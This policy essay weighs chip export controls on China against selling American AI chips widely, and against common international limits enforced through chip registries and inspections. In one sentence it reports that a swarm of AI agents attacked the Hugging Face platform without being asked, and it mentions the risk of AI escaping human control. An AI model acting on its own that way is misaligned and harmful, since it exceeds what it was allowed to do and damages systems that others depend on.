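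In Amodei's plan, democracies would start the coalition, and other countries could join if they met its standards, until ideally the whole world belonged to it. He wants the advantage of joining over staying out to grow steadily. The main attraction of membership is access to the supply chain, which is worth much less if countries outside the coalition can buy good enough chips from Huawei. The plan therefore depends on China being unable to export many.

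Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include bans on using fully autonomous weapons at home and on the government buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Amodei says American law still allows such purchases, so the United States, the leading member, would not yet meet the coalition's standards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic, in which democracies wall themselves off from autocracies. That description fits the chip controls, though the Western bloc did not pair its own export controls with an offer to admit the Soviet Union.

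### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and claims that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies act now.

In the preferred scenario, governments have closed the loopholes in the chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. When an American laboratory releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell to few countries beyond a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington has more leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI.

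In the other scenario, governments have not tightened the controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China meets its needs at home with American chips bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. This frees Huawei and Alibaba to export data centres with older chips, which run cheaper, second-rate models across the developing world. Chinese military hackers, using AI that is nearly the best, get further into other countries' infrastructure.

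In its summary of the paper, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario American models are still slightly better. The danger described there comes from China using nearly equal models faster and more widely. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It also leaves out the possibility that China catches up with its own chips despite tight controls, or stays behind even with loose ones. Both scenarios therefore assume that American policy decides the result.

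### Using the lead to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei gave the lead another purpose. He was alarmed that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

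The plan needs a lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's reasoning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, which by Amodei's rule would allow democracies to slow by about half a year. The slowdown of a year or two that he wants would require a lead of roughly the size Anthropic described in May.

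Amodei therefore asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he also wanted tighter security, but sees an unresolved tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Amodei would answer that the restrictions slow China by more than pacing slows America. That answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on the restrictions working.

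In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law requiring AI companies to assess, test and pace their models. He again rejected a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He also restated the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

### The five premises

The argument in these writings has five premises:

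1. AI will decide which countries have military and economic power (taken up in *Whether a lead makes AI safer or more democratic*).
2. Computing power limits how good a country's AI can be (*Does less computing power mean weaker AI?*).
3. China cannot soon replace foreign chips and tools with its own (*How fast China can make its own chips*, and disputed in *The case for selling American chips widely*).
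4. Governments and companies can close the leaks (*How many restricted chips China still gets*, *Protecting models from theft, copying and foreign use* and, on allies' willingness to help, *What the controls cost companies and allies*).
5. A lead is safer in democratic hands (*Whether a lead makes AI safer or more democratic*, and disputed in *The case for common limits instead of a lead*).

**AI and national power.** Amodei expects AI soon to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government could set ten million of them to work on military strategy and ten million on making drones. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, though the lead Anthropic hopes for is shorter than three years. Anthropic's best example of AI adding to national power is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find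 software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

Bauschard objects that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained people, and China has plenty of factories. Amodei made China's industrial base part of his argument in 2025, which lends the objection some support. The premise that a lead matters is most convincing for hacking, which requires little besides software and computers.

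**Compute as the limit.** Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total processing performance of Huawei's chips at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It answers the objection that a shortage will make Chinese engineers more inventive by arguing that better methods multiply compute without replacing it, and that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to those methods. As AI takes over more of this research, the country with more compute should pull further ahead. Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

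80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which makes its lead of only six months hard to explain. Either compute matters less than Anthropic thinks, or Chinese laboratories are getting much of what they need from American chips and models. Anthropic gives the second explanation, so its argument for the importance of compute depends on this access being large.

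Supporters of export controls point out that China began its push for self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, with the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. Anthropic argues that years of state money have not produced a rival to the American and allied industry. CSIS thinks that Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity by now if the first Trump administration had not blocked their access to EUV machines.

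The premise has to hold only until powerful AI arrives. In its 2025 submission on the Diffusion Framework, Anthropic estimated that this might happen by 2027 and urged the government to act while controls could still determine who built it first. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, China will have had another decade to build its own chip industry, and the case for restriction will be much weaker.

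Anthropic wants bigger enforcement budgets and tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools. It cites a smuggling case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In May it said that American law did not cover rented chips, a gap the November rule now tries to close.

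Chinese laboratories can also benefit from American technology without importing chips. Anthropic says that they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. In a July 2026 post, Amodei wrote that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would normally allow, and can bring it "within a few months of the US frontier" but not past it (NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*). Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal and wants American laboratories to share information about it with each other and the government.

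Theft of the weights would be worse, since anyone with a copy can run the model itself. Amodei would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights, test their defences with simulated attacks and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

*Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, says that evasion proves the controls matter, because China would not need a black market if it could buy openly. Smuggling does show that Chinese buyers want more of the chips than they can get legally, but not that the shortage left after smuggling is big enough to hold China back.

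Authoritarian rule has always needed people to watch, arrest and punish, and people can refuse. Anthropic fears that AI could remove this limit, and points to China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing, while a large lead would give democracies room for caution and make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to any company or government, including democratic ones, and he wants checks on both.

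### Where other supporters differ

Most think tanks on this side care more about tools than about chips. CNAS (2026) calls a focus on chips alone "shortsighted", because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while limits on production have a much longer effect on what China can make. FDD Action adds that lithography machines, at about $100 million each, are easier to control than memory or packaging.

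The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that the 2022 controls left a critical gap because SMIC and Huawei could still acquire DUV machines for making advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations wants to ban all of China from acquiring any tool capable of advanced production, because controls on named companies cannot keep up with new factories and complicated ownership. It also wants to stop China from dominating the market for older types of chips, which goes beyond Anthropic's concern with AI.

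On the right, American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* presents a ban on chip and tool sales as the truly "America First" policy. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that compute is China's "principal chokepoint". He thought recent American policy and enforcement had drifted, although the administration still said it aimed to deny China the best chips.

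The position has support from both parties in Congress. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, though some may not have shipped. Republican Michael McCaul, the committee's former chairman, said "we are arming China" (RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026)).

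Other members are less absolute:

- John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, opposed the return of the H20 to the Chinese market but agreed with one reason for it, which was to keep American technology the global standard (The Tribune's *US lawmaker warns against H20 chip sales to China*). He wants to deny chips to China's military while the rest of the world runs on American AI.
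- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat at the time, called controls "absolutely necessary" but not enough without investment in research, energy and manufacturing and a better immigration system (Semafor's *Debatable* (2025)).
- Todd Young, a Republican senator, told Semafor that the arguments for and against selling the H20 both made sense to him. He wants limits based on measurable features of chips that officials would revise over time.

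Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead, but said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions now that the government had curbed remote access (WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Trump also wants to keep China behind, but he attacked Amodei's call to slow down, which is how Amodei now wants to use the lead.

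### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic would profit from much of what it proposes. Chinese companies offer models close to its own at a fraction of the price, and controls on chips and distillation would make those models weaker or more expensive. In the 2028 scenario Anthropic prefers, a few laboratories, all American, lead the field, and Chinese firms hardly compete abroad. Restrictions would also leave more of TSMC's limited capacity for American buyers, and Anthropic needs many chips.

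Anthropic also has a stock market listing ahead, and The New Indian Express puts its expected value above $2 trillion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been profitable for two quarters in a row and is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the regulation he wants would burden newcomers far more than established companies, and that open models may be Anthropic's greatest long-term competitors. Amodei denies that he is protecting his business and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*).

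Self-interest probably does not fully explain Amodei's support for chip controls. He proposed restricting chips in 2024, before Chinese models threatened Anthropic's sales, and the controls help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Nvidia has at least as large a financial interest in the opposite policy. The conflict of interest matters most for claims outsiders cannot easily check, such as how much Chinese laboratories gain from distilling Claude. Anthropic holds the account records and would benefit if lawmakers believed the highest estimates.

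## The case for selling American chips widely

Nvidia also says it wants America to lead in AI, but it and its allies in the Trump administration judge the lead mainly by how much of the world's AI runs on American technology. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that the White House looks at market share. Anthropic judges the lead by how many months American models are ahead.

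Jensen Huang has argued for this view longer and more publicly than anyone. Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November 2026, two weeks after the *New York Times* report about Megaspeed. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the board looked for a successor, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang's allies in government have included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, 2025 White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Sacks's deputy Sriram Krishnan. His allies outside government include Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

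### From chip sales to a lasting lead

Huang made his fullest case in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 conversation in which he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about China for more than half an hour. He started with developers, half of whom he said are in China. People who write AI software want it to run on as many machines as possible. Nvidia has several hundred million processors in use, and every large cloud company rents them out, so it makes sense to write for Nvidia first. The software then attracts more buyers, who attract more developers. If Chinese developers leave, Huawei starts to benefit from the same cycle.

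The second step is that sales pay for the design of the next chips, and Nvidia releases a new generation every year. Krishnan adds that sales to China take revenue from Huawei, which slows its progress. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that every customer America turns away helps pay for a rival system. He writes that Nvidia dominated China's market for AI chips five years ago. Now Huawei has more customers, more research and more production, and other Chinese companies are building software, networking equipment and models around its chips. But China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, so it is uncertain how much of this growth the controls caused.

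Nvidia hardly needs Chinese customers to fund its research at present. Patel put its revenue at about $60 billion a quarter, and Huang agreed that Nvidia had too few chips to meet demand, so it can sell most of what Chinese customers don't buy to others. The argument about Huawei's revenue is stronger, because Huawei's customers would often prefer Nvidia, but it holds only if Beijing lets them buy Nvidia's chips. Axios reported in September 2025 that Beijing had just told its large technology companies to stop buying them, and Castro concedes that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington allows it. If Beijing admits only as many American chips as Huawei can't supply, the sales add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

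The last step in the argument concerns standards. Chinese companies publish more open models than anyone else, and Huang fears that these models will one day run best on Huawei's chips. Buyers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia who want a system that works out of the box would then choose Huawei too. He told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He also claimed that similar policies had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, but gave no details. Lucent, once the largest American maker of network equipment, probably declined more because of the telecoms crash of the early 2000s than because of export policy.

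The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, as evidence of this kind of dependence. Transsion built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025, and the institute says that over 40 per cent of African smartphone users now get a Chinese model by default. This shows that defaults matter, but it is an odd argument for selling chips to China, because DeepSeek trained its early models on Nvidia chips and they still reached African phones.

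Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objects that it matters little whose chip runs a model. Patel made the same point to Huang with the example of a Chinese laboratory that was first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, and then sold it across the developing world on Nvidia hardware. Huang agreed that this would not be good, but answered that China already had enough computing power to build such a model, so withholding chips would lose America a market without preventing the danger.

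### What a laboratory must rewrite

The step about developers depends on how hard it is to leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A laboratory can copy a model's weights to any chip, because they are only numbers. Its engineers usually describe the model in PyTorch, a free framework that works with many makers' chips, so most of that code can stay too. The difficulty is in the software layers beneath PyTorch.

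Each operation in the model, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, needs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the chip's thousands of arithmetic units. Nvidia supplies ready-made kernels for the common operations in a library called cuBLAS. Another library, NCCL, lets many chips exchange results during training. To move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend, a laboratory has to:

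- replace Nvidia's libraries with Huawei's equivalents;
- rewrite the kernels that its own engineers wrote in CUDA, for example to speed up the part of the model that relates each word to the others;
- divide the model among the chips again, since the new ones have different amounts of memory and different connections;
- run everything on the new chips and track down wrong results, crashes and slow steps.

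The last task can be the most frustrating. When a program fails, Huang said, developers want to know that the fault is in their own code and not in "the mountain of code underneath". Developers using Nvidia's software can usually assume the fault is in their own code, because Nvidia's has been through years of use.

A kernel that works may still be slow. Huang compared a general-purpose processor to a Cadillac, which anyone can drive well, and Nvidia's chips to Formula 1 cars. Nvidia assigns its own engineers to the large AI laboratories, and he said they often make a laboratory's software run twice as fast, which has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia to another supplier has to find those gains again on the new chips.

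Large laboratories can do the work needed to use chips other than Nvidia's, and several have. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. OpenAI writes kernels in Triton, a language it developed that can also produce code for other makers' chips. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said, correctly, that switching takes a lot of work. But the Chinese laboratories that worry Washington most also have excellent engineers. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips. CUDA therefore probably has a stronger hold on start-ups, universities and smaller companies than on frontier laboratories.

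AI may loosen that hold further. Patel pointed out that a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs, which makes writing kernels a good task for AI to learn. He also noted that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, but Chinese rivals still overtook them there. Huang replied that a driver can change car brands overnight, while processor designs such as x86 and Arm have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He is right that switching computing platforms is harder than switching cars, but his own warning that Chinese developers are already moving to Huawei shows that the hold isn't permanent.

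### Exporting the whole package

The Trump administration made this argument policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS (2025) describes the change as a move from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it. The administration wanted to supply every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and called failing to meet their demand "an unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement*, 2025).

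An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete system. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), requires five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
2. tools for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
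5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Each group must name its target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help it wants and obey American export controls. The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk and money for feasibility studies. A customer that gets its chips, cloud services, models and applications from one group has much more to replace if it switches suppliers than one that buys only chips, so the package extends the software tie to whole governments and industries.

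The programme took 16 months to produce its first list. Companies sent in 78 applications between April and June 2026, and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then the administration had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, with SI short for "Super Intelligence". The chosen groups get government help in finding buyers, but not contracts. They also get faster handling of export licences, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, and appear in a catalogue that American officials show to foreign buyers. On 30 November the department opened a second route for groups formed around a single deal, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This route is more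 practical, but it drops the idea of a complete package.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This risk is clearest in the Gulf states. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement allowing exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, which can pay for them without American loans. Public money would probably change more decisions in poorer countries, where Huawei competes on price.

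Qatar is also a monarchy, so deals like this one spread American technology without necessarily strengthening democracies. Amodei's coalition would share chips too, but its members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The executive order's conditions instead concern security and export law.

### Which chips stay in America

Even advocates of selling American chips widely want to keep the best ones from China. In July 2025 Sacks said that America should not sell China its latest chips, but defended selling the H20 because it was a "deprecated chip" that could take business from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He worried more about restricting sales to other countries. If America was too strict with friendly countries, he said, it might one day find "Huawei is everywhere" (Tom's Hardware, *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China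 catching up*). Huang told Patel that nobody was arguing for selling China everything, and that American laboratories get the first chance to buy each new generation, including Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

The Action Plan also included restrictions. The administration wanted chips that can report their location, to make diversion harder, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also planned new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, and threatened to impose tariffs or a wider foreign direct product rule on allies that didn't adopt matching controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*. Selling chips while refusing the tools to make them is a coherent policy, because China can then buy decent chips but struggles to make better ones, and so remains a customer.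 Lutnick more crudely described this as keeping China "addicted to the American technology stack".

It is harder to say where to draw the line between selling chips and withholding them. Just Security notes that the plan promised to deny adversaries advanced computing power a week after the administration had approved the H20 for China, and gave little guidance on how to weigh the two aims. Five months later Trump approved the much faster H200, and he has since talked of allowing Blackwell once Nvidia has something newer. The limit therefore rises with each new generation of American chips. This is close to the fixed gap that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in 2021 and Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

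A limit on chip quality also does little to limit quantity. If all the chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were shipped, they would provide computing power equal to more than a fifth of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Huang says such sales are safe because America has a hundred times more computing power than any other country. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much as China.

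The administration will also tighten controls when it thinks chips are getting past them, as it did with the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. It announced that rule and the list of export groups on the same day.

### How soon powerful AI arrives

Whether to sell chips or withhold them depends largely on timing. In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Brookings discusses, Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) or level off for a long time. They argued that if it accelerates, rivals will find the results hard to copy quickly, and America should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

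The Brookings essay, published in February 2026, accepts that reasoning but expects AI progress to level off. In that case, models would become much alike, Chinese laboratories would catch up even with worse chips, and a lead of a few months would matter little. The controls would then mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. The essay therefore supports the direction of Trump's looser policy.

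Restricting chip sales and allowing them also bring benefits at different speeds. A Chinese laboratory can start training on an H200 within weeks of installing it, while dependence on American software and standards takes years to build. If powerful AI is two years away, that dependence will come too late to matter. If it is twenty years away, China has time to replace American chips, and it may matter more whose technology the rest of the world is used to. Either policy is hard to reverse if it proves wrong, because America can't recall chips it has shipped, and developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei may not return to American chips.

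The essay claimed that AI "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest improvements. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This removes much of the essay's evidence that superintelligence isn't near, though it doesn't prove that it is. By the essay's reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger.

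Huang doesn't accept that timing decides the question. When Patel said the next few years were critical, Huang replied that this made it all the more important for the world's models to run on American technology during those years. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese cyberattack, and Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". He also rejected any comparison of chips to enriched uranium. When Patel insisted that better chips meant more computing power for China, Huang answered, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" His position makes sense if a little more computing power wouldn't much change what China can do.

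### What the sellers stand to gain

Huang put Nvidia's margin at about 70 per cent, so sales to China would be very profitable. In July 2025, after Huang had lobbied at the White House and visited Beijing, Washington let the H20 back into China. The decision restored billions of dollars in potential revenue, and shares in Nvidia and AMD rose by more than 4 per cent in early trading (Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The government also takes a share of the proceeds. Axios points out that this works against the administration's own argument, because the money comes from the companies whose growth the sales are meant to finance. The note to Castro's essay discloses that ITIF has corporate supporters.

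Huang made the same accusation against the other side, telling Patel that the controls gave up a whole market "for the benefit of one company". He apparently meant Anthropic, in which Nvidia has reportedly invested $10 billion.

Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a reason to be careful with Huang's claims about Huawei, since the case for selling gets stronger the more formidable Huawei looks. He cited Huawei's record year as proof that China can make its own AI chips, but Huawei also sells phones and network equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes the opposite, that Huawei's difficulty in catching up with Nvidia shows export controls are working.

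## The case for common limits instead of a lead

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chips, but both want America to stay ahead of China. Some critics reject that goal. Milton Mueller and Jeffrey Ding think being first matters much less than using a technology widely. Others think trying to be first makes AI more dangerous for everyone. Still others want to use the chip supply chain to hold all countries, including the United States, to the same limits.

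### Wide use instead of first invention

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that Georgia Tech professor Mueller helped found, argues that the AI race has no finish line. In its view, the Biden administration's controls treated AI like the atomic bomb, as if the first country to get it would hold supreme power. The group expects faster chips to bring only gradual gains while using more and more energy. It also doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war between America and China. In its example, the war in Iran, America had faster chips, better planes and better intelligence, but could not make the Iranian government surrender or stop it from blocking the Strait of Hormuz. This is fair evidence that better technology doesn't guarantee political results, but weaker evidence about a war between two equally strong countries.

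The historical argument comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that the country that gains most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry, is the one that spreads them fastest. This differs from the common explanation that a country grows strong by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits. The benefits of general-purpose technologies take decades to arrive because ordinary companies have to reorganise their work around them. Spreading these technologies therefore depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

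One of Ding's cases is how America overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914. He argues that America was better at spreading machine tools and the methods for making interchangeable parts. Specialised machines cut identical pieces, so workers could assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. These methods moved from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. America's colleges and technical schools trained many mechanical engineers, and shared standards, such as those for screw threads, made it easier to carry a method from one industry to another. If new industries had decided which country overtook Britain, Germany would have been the stronger candidate, since companies such as BASF and Bayer dominated the world market for synthetic dyes.

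If AI works the same way, the gap of months between the best American and Chinese models is a poor guide to which country will gain more from AI. Ding's theory doesn't predict a Chinese victory either. He has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

Ding's theory has two weaknesses as an argument against chip controls. First, his cases took decades, while Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development, and a government can use a model for hacking without first changing its whole economy. Second, wide use of AI requires chips, so denying them to China could slow the process Ding thinks matters most. The Internet Governance Project replies that China can make up for some of the shortage with cheap electricity. Since 2022 China has been linking data-rich provinces in the east to data centres in the west, where power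 is plentiful.

The group's conclusion is close to Huang's. It wants American companies to sell chips around the world, and it opposes the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. So a group can reject the idea of a finish line without supporting common limits. The argument for limits depends on the dangers of racing.

### Why racing can make everyone less safe

Suppose an American laboratory is three months ahead of a Chinese one, and properly testing a new model takes six months. If only the American laboratory tests, it falls three months behind, and if only the Chinese one does, it falls nine months behind. Each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does. If both skip them, they finish in the same order as if both had tested, but neither model has been tested.

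Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning and concludes that democracies need a lead longer than the time safety work takes. Its critics doubt that such a lead can last. They also expect that trying to win one will make China hurry, and the country that is behind has the strongest reason to cut corners.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls one result of this thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that governments should drop safety rules because any delay helps a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects three promises that he finds in it:

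- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- **Greater security.** Without rules, AI makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier now and could later help small groups build biological weapons. In the long run, competing countries might deploy systems that nobody can control.

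The security argument is the strongest of the three, because a model that helps terrorists make a weapon is dangerous whichever country built it. The comparison with cars is weaker, because emission rules created demand for electric cars, but safety tests for AI models don't create a comparable new market. The figures on the gap are from 2025, and models with similar test scores can differ greatly in what they can do. Still, the 80,000 Hours estimate that China is about six and a half months behind supports Abiri's point that leads in AI are short.

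Abiri argues against deregulation, but chip controls can exist alongside strict safety rules. His argument therefore applies more to Trump, who played down calls to slow AI in September 2026 by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", than to Amodei, who wants both chip controls and a law on pacing. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, November 2026), Abiri welcomed an American and Chinese plan to notify each other of AI incidents, but pointed out that it only helps after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

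Bauschard criticises Amodei directly, but agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need competitive cyber defences and autonomous weapons. He asks what it means to lead, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, hospitals and phones. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the government that owns it. Amodei has a partial answer, because he thinks Chinese projects would take risks that American companies try to prevent, and so counts losing control among the dangers of a Chinese lead.

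Bauschard's other objection is that a large American lead could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to building AI as capable as people. Chinese leaders could see the growing lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario as a sign that their time to act is running out. Anthropic makes the opposite forecast, that a large lead would make Beijing more willing to talk.

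Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and criticised Huang's case for selling chips to China, supports chip controls but objects to describing AI as a fight against China. He thinks talk of a race encourages recklessness on both sides and makes cooperation harder. The two views are compatible. During the Cold War, America signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology.

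### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes using access to chips to enforce safety rules. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

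In Belfield's version, each country would first regulate its own AI companies. A company would have to notify its government before a very large training run (currently one above 10^26 operations), protect the model from theft, report on how it uses its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators could eventually refuse permission for a training run or a release. A new International AI Agency would then check that each country's rules met a common standard, and would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

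Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry.
2. Officials track each chip from owner to owner and carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers build features into the chips that help with enforcement.
4. The agreement expands to support the agency's safeguards and monitoring.

He thinks chips suit this purpose even better than nuclear materials. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

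Access to chips under Belfield's plan depends only on safety rules, unlike membership of Amodei's coalition, so China could in principle qualify without changing its political system. But Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models together in one large project, and the plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. Beijing could reasonably see this as another way to secure an American lead.

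The incentive also works only as long as China can't make good enough chips itself. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if computing power stopped driving progress, or if companies learned to train large models across many scattered data centres. And Washington now offers chips without asking for safety rules in return. Its conditions on H200 sales don't cover the safety of the models that Chinese laboratories train with them.

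### What inspectors would have to check

Neither government would trust an agreement that the other could break unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a country could check where another country's AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether the model that country submits for testing is the one it uses.

Inspectors could locate the chips by visiting data centres, where they could count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. Chips that report their own location would require fewer visits, but their security would have to improve first. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make chips and developers can train one model across several small sites. Export controls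 make chips easier to locate by concentrating them in fewer countries, while smuggling makes them harder to locate.

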